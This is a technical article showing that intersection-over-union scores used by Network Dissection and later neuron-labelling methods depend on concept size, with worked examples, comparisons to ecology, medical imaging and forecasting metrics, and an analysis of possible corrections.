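# Concept-size bias when neurons and channels are scored by intersection over union

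## How a channel is scored against a concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding out what the individual channels of an image-recognition network respond to. A channel is one of the network's many internal outputs. The method labels a channel with a visual concept, such as "car" or "grass", by measuring how well the image regions where the channel is active overlap the regions that annotators marked as showing the concept. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two regions share divided by the area they occupy together. A family of later methods adopted this score. A weakness of IoU here is that it depends on how much of the images the concept covers, as well as on how well the channel detects the concept. Equally good detectors of a large and a small concept therefore get different scores, and a channel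 that matches no concept well tends to be labelled with a large one.

### Channels and activation maps

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a prediction through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides each filter over its input (the image or the previous layer's output) and computes a number at every position, high where the input resembles the pattern in the weights and low elsewhere. These numbers form an activation map, with one activation value per image location. A channel is one such map, though many papers call it a "unit", "neuron" or "filter". The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network that was a standard test case in early work, has 256 channels, each with 13 by 13 locations.

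Channels can respond to concepts that nobody assigned to them. Networks trained only to distinguish scenes such as kitchens and coastlines contain channels that are active on table lamps, although none of the training labels were for lamps. Finding such matches for thousands of channels requires images in which someone has already marked where objects such as lamps are.

### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues assembled those images from five existing collections and named the result Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It contains over 60,000 images. The labels fall into six categories:

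| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel, by an automatic rule |

The rows add up to 1,376 classes, but the extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives a total of 1,197. The totals probably differ because one word can occur in several categories. Some concepts also have no outline, because a scene or texture label applies to the entire picture. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which built on the same dataset, counted 682 concepts with pixel masks.

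The spread in the third column is already large. An average colour occurs in nearly every image and an average scene in 38.

### From activations to a label

For each channel *k*, Bau and colleagues first collect the activation values at every location of every image and set a threshold *T*ₖ that only the top 0.5% exceed. In AlexNet's fifth layer, that is roughly 50,000 of 10 million values, or less than one location per image on average. Because each channel has its own threshold, a channel with generally high values gains no advantage over one with low values.

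The activation map is much coarser than the annotation, so the second step enlarges it to the annotation's resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring grid points by weighted averaging. The activation mask, *M*ₖ, is the set of locations where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. Applying the threshold after enlargement means the mask's share of the area can differ slightly from 0.5%. Fong and Vedaldi apply the threshold before enlarging. The concept mask, *L*꜀, is the set of locations that annotators marked as showing concept *c*.

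The score then compares the two masks over the whole set of images *x*:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The method computes this score for every concept in Broden and names the channel after the highest-scoring concept. If that score exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector of the concept. Bau and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by counting the distinct concepts that have a detector in it.

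Bau and colleagues sum only over images that contain at least one label of the same category as *c*. Texture photographs, for example, carry no object labels, so activity on them should not count as errors for "car". The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released also counts a channel's activity only in such images, and it assigns each concept to a single category for this purpose. The sum for a colour covers practically the whole dataset, while the sum for a texture covers only the texture photographs, of which there are at most 47 × 140 = 6,580. An average texture therefore occupies at least 2% of the area that counts, compared with about 0.2% of Broden as a whole.

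The threshold, however, is set over the entire dataset, so a channel is active on 0.5% of the area of Broden as a whole but can cover a quite different share of the images used to compute a particular IoU. A channel that is active only on texture photographs covers at least 4.5% of their area, nine times the nominal 0.5%, while a channel that is never active on them covers none of it.

In the images that count, the code treats unlabelled pixels as pixels without the concept. According to a comment in the code, ignoring them instead does not work "that well".

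### One overlap by hand

The grid below represents a single image of 6 by 6 locations. C marks locations where only the concept is present, A marks those where only the channel is active, and B marks those where the concept is present and the channel is active.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  C  C  B  B  A
.  C  C  B  B  A
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .
```

The concept mask has 8 locations, the activation mask has 6, and they share 4. The union counts the shared locations once, so its size is 8 + 6 − 4 = 10, and the IoU is 4/10 = 0.4.

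Three other quantities describe the same picture. The hit rate is the share of concept locations where the channel is active, here 4/8 = 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining locations where it is active, 2/28 or about 0.07. Precision is the share of active locations that show the concept, 4/6 or about 0.67. A channel can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a channel that is active everywhere has a hit rate of 1, the best possible value, and a false-alarm rate of 1, the worst.

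### Coverage, size and frequency

The coverage of a mask is the share of all locations in the dataset that it occupies. In the grid, coverage is 8/36 for the concept and 6/36 for the channel. A concept's coverage depends on its size, which is the area it occupies in the images that contain it, and its frequency, which is the share of images that contain it. When all images have the same dimensions, coverage is frequency times average size.

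Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images. Ice rinks appear in 10 of them and fill half of each. Door handles appear in 500 and fill 1% of each. The rink's coverage is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, and the handle's is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%. The formula above uses only totals, so two channels with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, one for rinks and one for handles, get exactly the same IoU, although one concept is fifty times the size of the other. What enters a score summed over the dataset is coverage, and size matters through it. (A small object has a practical handicap besides: 1% of an image is less than two locations on a 13-by-13 map.)

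Fong and Vedaldi sum only over images that contain the concept, so how often the concept appears in the dataset no longer affects its share of the area counted. The rink then covers 50% of that area and the handle 1%. Activity in images without the concept also doesn't lower the score, so a channel that is active on many unrelated things scores higher than it would if all images were counted.

Fong and Vedaldi also compute IoU separately for each image, and averaging those values gives a different result from summing. For example, a channel might be active on 600 of the 900 locations that a car fills in a close-up and nowhere else in that image, and inactive throughout a street scene in which a distant car fills 10 locations. The two images score 0.67 and 0, for an average of 0.33. Summing the intersections and unions first gives 600/910, or 0.66, so the second image barely affects the score.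 Averaging gives every image equal weight instead of favoring large instances of a concept as summing does, but it needs a rule for images that contain neither the concept nor any activity, where the ratio is 0/0.

### How high the scores go

In practice the scores are low. The channels showcased on the project page of Bau and colleagues score between 0.058 and 0.293. A results page for one 256-channel layer, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists one car channel at 0.19, another at 0.05, and six tree channels between 0.04 and 0.06. If the two masks have equal area, an IoU of 0.04 means that about 8% of each mask overlaps the other. This gives some support to the complaint in Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that units said to represent a concept are often only weakly active together with it.

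A channel with a low IoU can still be useful. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports an airplane channel with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on its peak activation separated airplane photographs from others in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Deciding whether an image contains an airplane is easier than tracing its outline, so a channel can do the first well and still have a low IoU.

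The 2017 paper also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters looked at 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people; for the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only channels that people had already found interpretable. The test is also poor at catching labels that are too broad, since a rater who sees 15 patches of car windows may well accept "car".

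### What later methods kept

Later work changed the labels and the range of activations more than it changed the score. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model instead of human annotators to mark 1,825 concepts and raised the share of active locations to 1%, but kept IoU and the 4% cutoff. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept IoU and the 0.5% threshold but allowed logical combinations of concepts as labels. With single concepts, the best label for a channel in their network reached an IoU of only 0.059 on average. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends this approach to lower activations by dividing up each channel's range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes the divisions as five buckets, each with its own explanation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations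 for Neurons* (2025) still uses IoU as its objective, and its search is certain to find the combination with the highest IoU.

### The claim of comparability

Bau and colleagues called IoU "an objective confidence score for interpretability that is *comparable across networks*", and their main results depend on that comparability. They ranked ResNet above VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet by number of detectors, and found more detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on objects. The ranking of these standard mid-2010s image classifiers is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the reasoning behind it.

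Comparing two networks' scores on a single concept is fairly safe. Both networks are given the same images and the same concept mask, and their channels are active on the same share of the dataset, so the channel with the higher score overlaps that concept better. Counting detectors also involves comparing scores between concepts, first when the highest of 1,197 scores decides a channel's name, and again when the same cutoff of 0.04 applies to a door handle and to the sky. Bau and colleagues tested other cutoffs and found that the order of the networks stayed the same. But a different cutoff still treats all concepts alike, so at any cutoff, a network whose channels follow small things could have fewer detectors than an equally selective network whose channels follow large ones.

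## Why IoU depends on the size of the concept

Whether a channel passes the 0.04 cutoff depends on how well it matches a concept, but also on how much of the dataset the two masks cover. A little algebra separates the two. Write *a* for the coverage of the activation mask, *p* for the coverage of the concept mask, and *i* for the share of all locations that lie in both. The union covers *a* + *p* − *i*, so

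$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{i}{a+p-i}$$

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* divides the union into the activation mask and "extras", the concept locations where the channel is inactive. A channel's activation mask stays the same as the method tries different concepts, so only the overlap and the extras change. A larger concept gives the channel more locations to overlap by chance, which raises the scores of poor matches. It also tends to bring more extras, which limit the scores of good matches.

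### The ceiling

Two masks of different sizes cannot coincide. Their intersection is no larger than the smaller mask and their union is no smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}\le\frac{\min(a,p)}{\max(a,p)}$$

The IoU of two masks is at most the smaller mask's area divided by the larger's, and it reaches this ceiling when one mask lies entirely inside the other. Suppose grass covers 5% of a dataset and a channel is active on 0.5% of the dataset, always on grass. The channel's precision is perfect, but its IoU is 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. Its IoU with a concept that covers 0.05% of the dataset is also at most 0.1, and reaches 0.1 if the channel's mask includes the whole concept.

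Outside computer vision, IoU is usually called the Jaccard index or, in chemistry, the Tanimoto coefficient, and people who search large databases with it use the ceiling to save time. Kristensen, Nielsen and Pedersen (2010), in *A tree-based method for the rapid screening of chemical fingerprints*, represented molecules as strings of bits and searched two million of them for close matches to a given molecule. They credit Swamidass and colleagues with the observation that the number of 1-bits in each string is enough to bound the similarity. If the given molecule has 100 1-bits and the search requires a similarity of 0.9, only molecules with 90 to 111 can qualify, and the program skips the rest. *ShallowBlocker* (2023) applies the lower limit to the matching of database records. *Speeding-up the Verification Phase of Set Similarity Joins in the GPGPU paradigm* (2018) gives both limits under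 the name "length filter": two sets *r* and *s* can reach a similarity of *t* only if

$$t\,|r|\le|s|\le\frac{|r|}{t}$$

The same inequality determines which concepts can have a detector in Network Dissection. The activation mask covers 0.5% of the dataset and the cutoff is 0.04, so the concept's coverage has to be between 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.02% and 0.5%/0.04 = 12.5%. Outside that range, no channel can pass, however well it follows the concept. (The limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues count only images with labels in the concept's category, which changes both coverages.)

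Colours come close to the upper limit. If Broden's automatic rule gives each pixel one of the eleven colours, the average colour covers 9.1% of the dataset and has an IoU ceiling of 0.055. To reach an IoU of 0.04, a channel needs about 74% of its active locations to show that colour. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the dataset, 7.7% is enough. The ceiling is therefore highest for concepts whose coverage is close to the channel's own, rather than for the largest concepts, and a different activation threshold would change which concepts those are.

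### Overlap by chance

Suppose a channel has nothing to do with a concept. It is active on a share *a* of the concept's locations, just as it is everywhere else, so the two masks share *ap* of all locations. Putting *i* = *ap* into the formula for IoU gives the chance level:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{ap}{a+p-ap}$$

This formula divides the average intersection by the average union, which in general differs from the average IoU. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two are equal here if the locations are independent of one another. The proof fixes the size of the union. Whatever that size, each location in the union has a probability of *ap*/(*a* + *p* − *ap*) of belonging to both masks, so the expected IoU equals that probability. In real masks, neighbouring pixels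 are not independent because objects and activations both come in patches, so the formula is an approximation, and individual scores scatter more widely around it than they would if pixels were independent.

With the activation mask at 0.5% of the dataset, the two limits are as follows:

| Concept coverage | Chance level | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
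| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.0040 | 0.25 |
| 12.5% | 0.0048 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.0049 | 0.025 |

An unrelated channel scores about six times as high on a concept that covers 20% of the dataset as on one that covers 0.1%. Most of the increase occurs before the concept's coverage reaches 2%. This chance score cannot exceed 0.005, the channel's own coverage.

These chance levels are far below 0.04, so accidental overlap alone is unlikely to turn a channel into a detector. But when a channel matches no concept well, its best match tends to be a large one. Suppose a channel is active twice as often on a concept as in the dataset overall, so that *i* = 2*ap*. Its IoU is 0.0099 if the concept covers 20% of the dataset and 0.0017 if it covers 0.1%. To reach 0.0099 on the smaller concept, the channel would have to be active there about 12 times as often as overall.

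When matches are strong, the order can reverse, with the smaller concept scoring higher. A channel that is active only on the 20% concept scores 0.025, while one whose mask includes all of the 0.1% concept scores 0.2. Small concepts can also score high by luck. A rare concept occurs in few images, so a couple of accidental overlaps can lift its score well above the chance level, and a method that tries about 1,200 concepts creates many opportunities for this to happen.

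Weak matches are common. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* compares the best possible combination of up to three concepts with the one the usual search finds, using one layer from each of three networks. Among the channels where the two differed, the best combinations had an average IoU of 0.077 in ResNet18, 0.049 in AlexNet and 0.041 in DenseNet161. A single concept can't score higher than the best combination for the same channel.

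Ecologists have run into the same problem with the Jaccard index, which they use to measure how often two species occur in the same places. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) showed in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* that a value of 0.6 can indicate strong avoidance or strong attraction, depending on how widespread the species are. Two species that each live on 80 of 100 islands must share at least 60. If they share exactly 60, they overlap as little as possible, yet the index is 60/100 = 0.6. Two species that each live on 40 of the islands and share 30 also get 30/50 = 0.6, although chance would give them only 16 islands in common.

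This dependence can change a study's conclusions. An analysis of plants in the Tuscan Archipelago using the Jaccard index found that communities were more stable on more isolated islands, contrary to the standard theory. When Mainali and colleagues repeated the analysis with an index based on the odds of co-occurrence, the relationship reversed. The forced overlap in the example of the 80 islands hardly arises in Network Dissection, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the dataset can avoid any concept that covers less than 99.5%. However, the chance level and ceiling still shift there.

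### Equal skill, unequal score

The ceiling and the chance level describe the best possible match and no match at all. For a detector in between, let *h* be the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The masks share *hp* of all locations. False alarms occupy *f*(1 − *p*), and the union consists of the concept plus the false alarms, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{hp}{p+f(1-p)}=\frac{h}{1+f\,\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

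In the second form, coverage affects IoU through the factor (1 − *p*)/*p*, which multiplies the false-alarm rate. This factor is the number of background locations for each concept location.

Take three channels that each detect a different concept with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, in a dataset of one million locations:

| Concept coverage | Concept locations | Hits (90%) | Background locations | False alarms (5%) | Union | IoU |
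|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300,000 | 270,000 | 700,000 | 35,000 | 335,000 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990,000 | 49,500 | 59,500 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 999,000 | 49,950 | 50,950 | 0.018 |

The number of hits falls in proportion to the concept's size, while false alarms increase slightly because there is more background. For the rarest concept, a channel has about 56 false alarms for every hit. To reach an IoU of 0.81 with the same hit rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.012%, more than 400 times lower.

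The ceiling accounts for most of the gap. The channel for the rarest concept is active on 50,850 locations, 51 times as many as the concept occupies, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.020, and it reaches about 90% of that. A channel with its threshold at the top 0.5% of activations could not have so many false alarms, so the example applies to detectors whose threshold is free to vary. Equal hit and false-alarm rates may not justify equal scores, since about 98% of the locations where this channel is active fall outside the concept.

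Medical imaging provides evidence from real data. Researchers in that field often use the Dice coefficient, 2*i*/(*a* + *p*), which ranks any two pairs of masks in the same order as IoU. In *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023) trained two types of network to outline lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Lesions occupied from less than 0.02% to more than 0.5% of the volume in the 59 test scans. One network's average Dice coefficient was 0.50 on the 30 scans with the least lesion tissue and 0.65 on the other 29. The other network's averages were 0.54 and 0.73. The rank correlation between Dice coefficient and share of lesion tissue was 0.48 for one network and 0.58 for the other.

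Scans with little lesion tissue might simply be harder to outline. To remove the effect of coverage, Raina and colleagues multiplied the false positives in each scan by a factor that depends on its share of lesion tissue. In the notation above, this leaves *h* and *f* unchanged and sets *p* to the same value for every scan. The correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.11, which suggests but doesn't quite prove that most of the relationship came from coverage. Networks may make many of their false alarms along the edges of lesions, so scans with more lesion tissue could have a higher false-alarm rate. The adjustment would then lower those scans' scores and could hide a real difference in skill.

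### Small errors and coarse maps

Size also matters when a channel is active in the right place and nowhere else, if its outline is slightly off. Take a square of *s* by *s* pixels and an activation mask of the same shape, shifted sideways by one pixel. The masks share *s*(*s* − 1) pixels and their union has *s*(*s* + 1), so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{s-1}{s+1}$$

If a square mask with sides of *s* pixels is shifted by one pixel parallel to a side, its IoU with the original mask is (*s* − 1)/(*s* + 1). This is 3/5 = 0.60 for *s* = 4 and 39/41 = 0.95 for *s* = 40. IoU also depends on the mask's shape. A 2 by 50 pixel strip has the same area as a 10 by 10 square, but a one-pixel shift across its width lowers its IoU to 0.33, compared with 0.82 for the square.

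Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, argued that IoU scores in Network Dissection depend on the size of the concept. In their example, annotators marked two pixels, and the channel is active on one of them and on one pixel outside. The two masks cover three pixels in total and share one, so the IoU is 1/3. With the same two mistakes on an annotation of 200 pixels, the IoU would be 199/201, or about 0.99.

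The argument assumes that errors stay about the same size in pixels as objects get larger. If errors grew in proportion, IoU would be the same at every scale, since doubling the dimensions of both masks leaves the ratio unchanged. *Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for the assumption from images that two people outlined independently. A refrigerator had more than 100 times the area of a wing, but the gap between the two outlines looked similar for both. The outlines' IoU was 0.97 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing. The shifted square gives similar scores, with an IoU of 0.81 when its side is about 9.5 pixels and 0.98 when it has 100 times that area. So even a channel that traced the wing as well as a person does might not score much above 0.81.

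Cheng and colleagues also enlarged and shrank annotated masks by a fixed number of pixels. The resulting IoU rose with the object's area, because an object's interior grows with the square of its width while its outline grows only in proportion to the width. They concluded that IoU is too tolerant of errors on large objects. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023), a thesis about finding objects with bounding boxes, argues from the same pattern that IoU is too strict with small objects. It adds that IoU corresponds poorly to human judgement.

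*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) notes that IoU tends to be higher for large objects. For *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues surveyed 62 specialists over several rounds and listed 37 sources of error, including the sensitivity of common metrics to small structures.

Segmentation researchers also use "bias toward large objects" for the weighting problem in the earlier two-car example, where the small car barely affected the summed score. According to *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Cordts and colleagues had already pointed out this bias and proposed weighting pixels by the size of the object they belong to. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends computing IoU separately for each image or object, because objects of the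 same class differ much less in size within an image than across a dataset. This gives small objects more weight but doesn't make their scores less sensitive to a one-pixel error. If every instance of a concept is a 4-by-4 square with the same one-pixel sideways shift, the IoU is 0.60 whether one averages the scores of individual objects or sums the pixel counts first.

Activation maps are so coarse that errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Suppose a map has 7 by 7 values and the annotation has 112 by 112 pixels, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16, or 256, pixels. Suppose also that the method enlarges the map by copying each value to its entire block. An object of 94 pixels that lies inside one block then has a maximum IoU of 94/256 = 0.37, which the channel reaches if it is active on that block alone. If the object is spread evenly over the corner where four blocks meet, the maximum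 is 94/1,024, or 0.09. But a square object of 33 by 33 pixels can score up to 1,024/1,089 = 0.94.

These sizes are realistic. Losch and colleagues report an average of 93.8 pixels per image for hair in Broden and 1,087.5 for the material "painted". Bau and colleagues interpolate bilinearly before thresholding, so their active regions can be smaller than a block and the limit of 0.37 doesn't hold exactly. But the interpolated map still contains only one measured value for every 256 pixels, so it can't show the outline of an object smaller than that.

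Losch and colleagues also had a way to check the labels that IoU produces. They inserted a layer into a segmentation network and trained each of its channels on one chosen concept, so they knew the right label in advance. They show the results for four channels:

| Trained concept | Best label by IoU | Second-best label |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso (0.07) | painted (0.06) |
| Lampshade | painted (0.07) | brown (0.06) |
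| Foot | torso (0.07) | black (0.05) |
| Wood | brown (0.07) | painted (0.07) |

None of the four gets the right label, and several of the wrong labels are colours or materials that cover large areas. Losch and colleagues attribute this to the greater effect of noise on small annotations, which is probably only part of the reason. The hair channel's IoU with hair can't have been much above 0.06, or hair would have been among the top two labels. Shifting a 94-pixel square by one pixel still leaves an IoU of 0.81, and the coarse grid allows 0.37 if the object lies within one block. False alarms over a large background are a more likely cause of such low values, because they can easily push the score below 0.1, as in the equal-skill example.

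### Area and frequency

The concept's size and its frequency affect the score in different ways:

| Effect | IoU summed over all images | IoU summed over images with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | size × frequency | size |
| Chance level | size × frequency | size |
| Unequal scores for equal skill | size × frequency | size |
| Small errors and coarse maps | size and shape | size and shape |

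The ice rink and the door handle from the earlier example have equal coverage, so they have the same ceiling and chance level when IoU is summed over all images. But small errors lower the handle's IoU more than the rink's. In an image of 112 by 112 pixels, a square rink that fills half the image would be about 79 pixels wide, and a square handle that fills 1% of it would be about 11 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift would leave an IoU of 0.98 for the rink and 0.83 for the handle.

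Frequency, on the other hand, can change a score even when the object and the channel stay the same. The channel above scores 0.15 on a concept with 1% coverage. Doubling the dataset with images that don't contain the concept reduces coverage to 0.5%. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate remain at 0.9 and 0.05, the IoU drops to 0.0045/0.05475 = 0.08.

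## What a score unaffected by size would have to satisfy

A concept's size changes IoU in more than one way, so "unbiased with respect to size" can mean several things. For example, a correction might give large and small concepts the same highest possible score and still favour large ones when the channel is unrelated to either. The table lists three meanings and a condition that any score for labels must meet. As before, *a* is the coverage of the activation mask and *p* is the coverage of the concept mask.

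| Requirement | Condition | Does IoU meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal maximum | The highest score two masks can reach is the same for all *a* and *p* | No, the ceiling is min(*a*,*p*)/max(*a*,*p*) |
| Equal chance level | An unrelated channel has the same expected score for all *a* and *p* | No, it is *ap*/(*a* + *p* − *ap*) |
| Equal skill | Channels with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate get the same score | No, the three channels above score 0.81, 0.15 and 0.018 |
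| Exact label | A label that is too broad or too narrow scores clearly lower than the one that fits | Yes |

The equal maximum and the equal chance level are old ideas in statistics. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2×2 tables*, compares formulas for how strongly two yes-or-no variables are associated. The properties he lists include a maximum of 1 however common each variable is, and a value of 0 when the variables are independent. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, call the equal chance level a "constant baseline" and consider it perhaps the most important of the less obvious properties. By their definition, a measure has a constant baseline if, for fixed true labels, random predictions get the same average score however many positives they contain. They prove that balanced accuracy has this property and IoU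 does not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of the background on which the channel is inactive. An unrelated channel is active on the same share *a* of the concept and the background, so it gets (*a* + 1 − *a*)/2 = 0.5 for any concept.

Equal skill has already been studied in weather forecasting, where IoU is a common score for forecasts of rare events. According to slides by Stephenson, Gilbert used the formula in 1884 under the name "ratio of verification", and later forecasters renamed it the threat score. Stephenson also says that Mason described in 1989 how the score depends on the base rate, the forecasters' term for *p*. The score tends to zero as the event becomes rarer. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, note that traditional measures generally degenerate in this way. They claim that their two replacements are independent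 of the base rate, which is the same property as equal skill.

The exact-label requirement has less to do with size than with the purpose of a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates it with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

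| Label | Hit rate | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Hit rate is the same for "pet" and the narrower labels, and precision is the same for "pet" and the broader one. Only IoU singles out "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction, so they call the hit rate "precision" and precision "recall". They turn the idea into two tests, one with missing labels and one with extra labels.

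### Losch and colleagues' criteria

Losch and colleagues set three criteria for a score of how well a layer's channels match concepts. It must be a single number, with 0 for no possible alignment and 1 for perfect overlap. It must allow comparison between models whose channels produce different ranges of values. And it must be "unbiased w.r.t. the concept area in the image".

They argue that Network Dissection meets none of these requirements. A layer gets the best possible result if every channel passes an IoU cutoff of only 0.04. Thresholding at the top 0.5% of activations can also give an empty mask for a channel that outputs only 0 or 1. In one layer of 25 such channels, Network Dissection with its default settings labelled 4, while the method of Losch and colleagues labelled 20.

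They do not define "unbiased", but their example suggests what they mean. In it, one miss and one false alarm reduce the IoU to 1/3 when the annotation has two pixels, but only to 0.99 when it has 200. If this difference is the bias, an unbiased score should fall by the same amount whenever the same number of pixels are wrong. This is a fourth meaning of "unbiased", and it is unworkable. Plain accuracy, the share of all pixels on which the two masks agree, satisfies it, since both channels in the example get 12,542/12,544 in an image of 112 by 112 pixels. But a channel that is never active gets the same score on the two-pixel concept, because it also gets two pixels wrong. This meaning also conflicts with the equal-skill requirement, under which the two channels should get different scores because their hit rates are 0.5 and 0.995.

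In their experiment, IoU gave wrong labels to channels trained on hair and other small concepts, which fits equal skill better. They object that a channel detecting hair should not lose that label because hair covers few pixels. The equal chance level probably matters too, since several of the wrong labels name concepts that cover large areas and overlap with almost anything. Their first criterion reserves the score of 1 for perfect overlap, which rules out an equal maximum.

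### Equal maximum against exact label

Dividing IoU by its ceiling gives every concept the same maximum, but any concept that contains the channel's mask or lies entirely inside it then scores 1. If a channel is active on 1,000 pixels, all of them inside a concept of 2,000 pixels, its IoU is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 and the ceiling is also 0.5, so the corrected score is 1. If the 1,000 pixels are car windows and the 2,000 are cars, "car" and "car window" tie at 1. A concept of 500 pixels that lies entirely inside the mask also scores 1.

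A different formula wouldn't avoid this. Once *a* and *p* are fixed, the overlap *i* determines the misses (*p* − *i*), the false alarms (*a* − *i*) and the remaining background, where the channel is inactive. Any score that rises with the overlap therefore reaches its maximum when one mask lies inside the other, at *i* = min(*a*,*p*). If that maximum is the same for all coverages, every nested pair of masks scores as high as a perfect match.

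Dividing by the ceiling also makes the chance level more uneven. Write *s* for the share of the smaller mask that lies inside the larger one. The corrected score is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{IoU}}{\text{ceiling}}=\frac{s}{1+(1-s)\,\frac{\min(a,p)}{\max(a,p)}}$$

When the masks differ greatly in size, this score is close to *s*. For an unrelated channel, *s* equals the coverage of the larger mask, so a large concept gets a high score by chance. If the activation mask covers 0.5% of the dataset, an unrelated channel scores 0.196 on a concept that covers 20% and 0.004 on one that covers 0.1%. The first score is 47 times the second, compared with about 6 times for plain IoU, and it is far above the usual cutoff of 0.04.

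One could correct for chance as well. Warrens proves that for a large family of coefficients, those that are linear in the overlap once the coverages are fixed, the two corrections together always produce the same formula, known as Loevinger's *H*:

$$H=\frac{i-ap}{\min(a,p)-ap}$$

The Dice coefficient belongs to this family, but IoU does not because it isn't linear in the overlap. *H* is 0 for unrelated masks of any size. It is still 1 for the 1,000 pixels inside the 2,000, because *i* equals min(*a*,*p*).

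Whether that is a defect depends on what the score is used for. Warrens gives the example of two test questions where everyone who answers the harder one correctly also answers the easier one correctly. A coefficient of 1 is reasonable there, even though more people answer the easier question correctly. But if two raters look for a trait and one finds it in more people than the other, they disagree, and a measure of agreement should stay below 1. Labeling a channel seems closer to the case of the two raters. If "car" applies to twice as many pixels as the channel is active on, the label is wrong for half of the pixels it applies to.

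### Equal skill against exact label

A score built only from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate meets the equal-skill requirement by construction. Its weakness appears when the concept is rare. Suppose a channel is active on exactly the 1,000 pixels, out of 1,000,000, that show a concept. Balanced accuracy and IoU are both 1. Now replace the label with one that covers only half of those pixels, as "dog" might for a channel that responds to dogs and cats:

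| | Right label (1,000 pixels) | Half the label (500 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | 500/500 = 1 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 500/999,500 ≈ 0.0005 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.99975 |
| IoU | 1 | 500/1,000 = 0.5 |

The label now misses half of the channel's activity, but those 500 pixels are a tiny part of the background. Oikarinen and colleagues show that halving a perfect label lowers IoU by 0.5 whatever *p* is, and lowers balanced accuracy by *p*/(2(2 − *p*)). For a concept that covers half the dataset, balanced accuracy drops by about 0.17.

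Balanced accuracy still ranks the right label first, but by such a small margin that one wrong pixel can reverse the order. If the annotators mark 1,001 pixels for the right label and the channel is active on 1,000 of them, the hit rate is 0.999 and balanced accuracy is 0.9995. The half label then ranks higher, at 0.99975, even though its IoU is 0.5 and the right label's is 0.999.

The problem extends to any score that varies continuously with the two rates, including the area under the ROC curve. The half label always has a hit rate of 1, and its false-alarm rate, *p*/(2 − *p*), approaches 0 as the concept becomes rarer, so its score must approach that of a perfect detector. The error is easy to see when a label is too broad. If the 1,000 active pixels lie inside a concept of 2,000, the hit rate is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.75.

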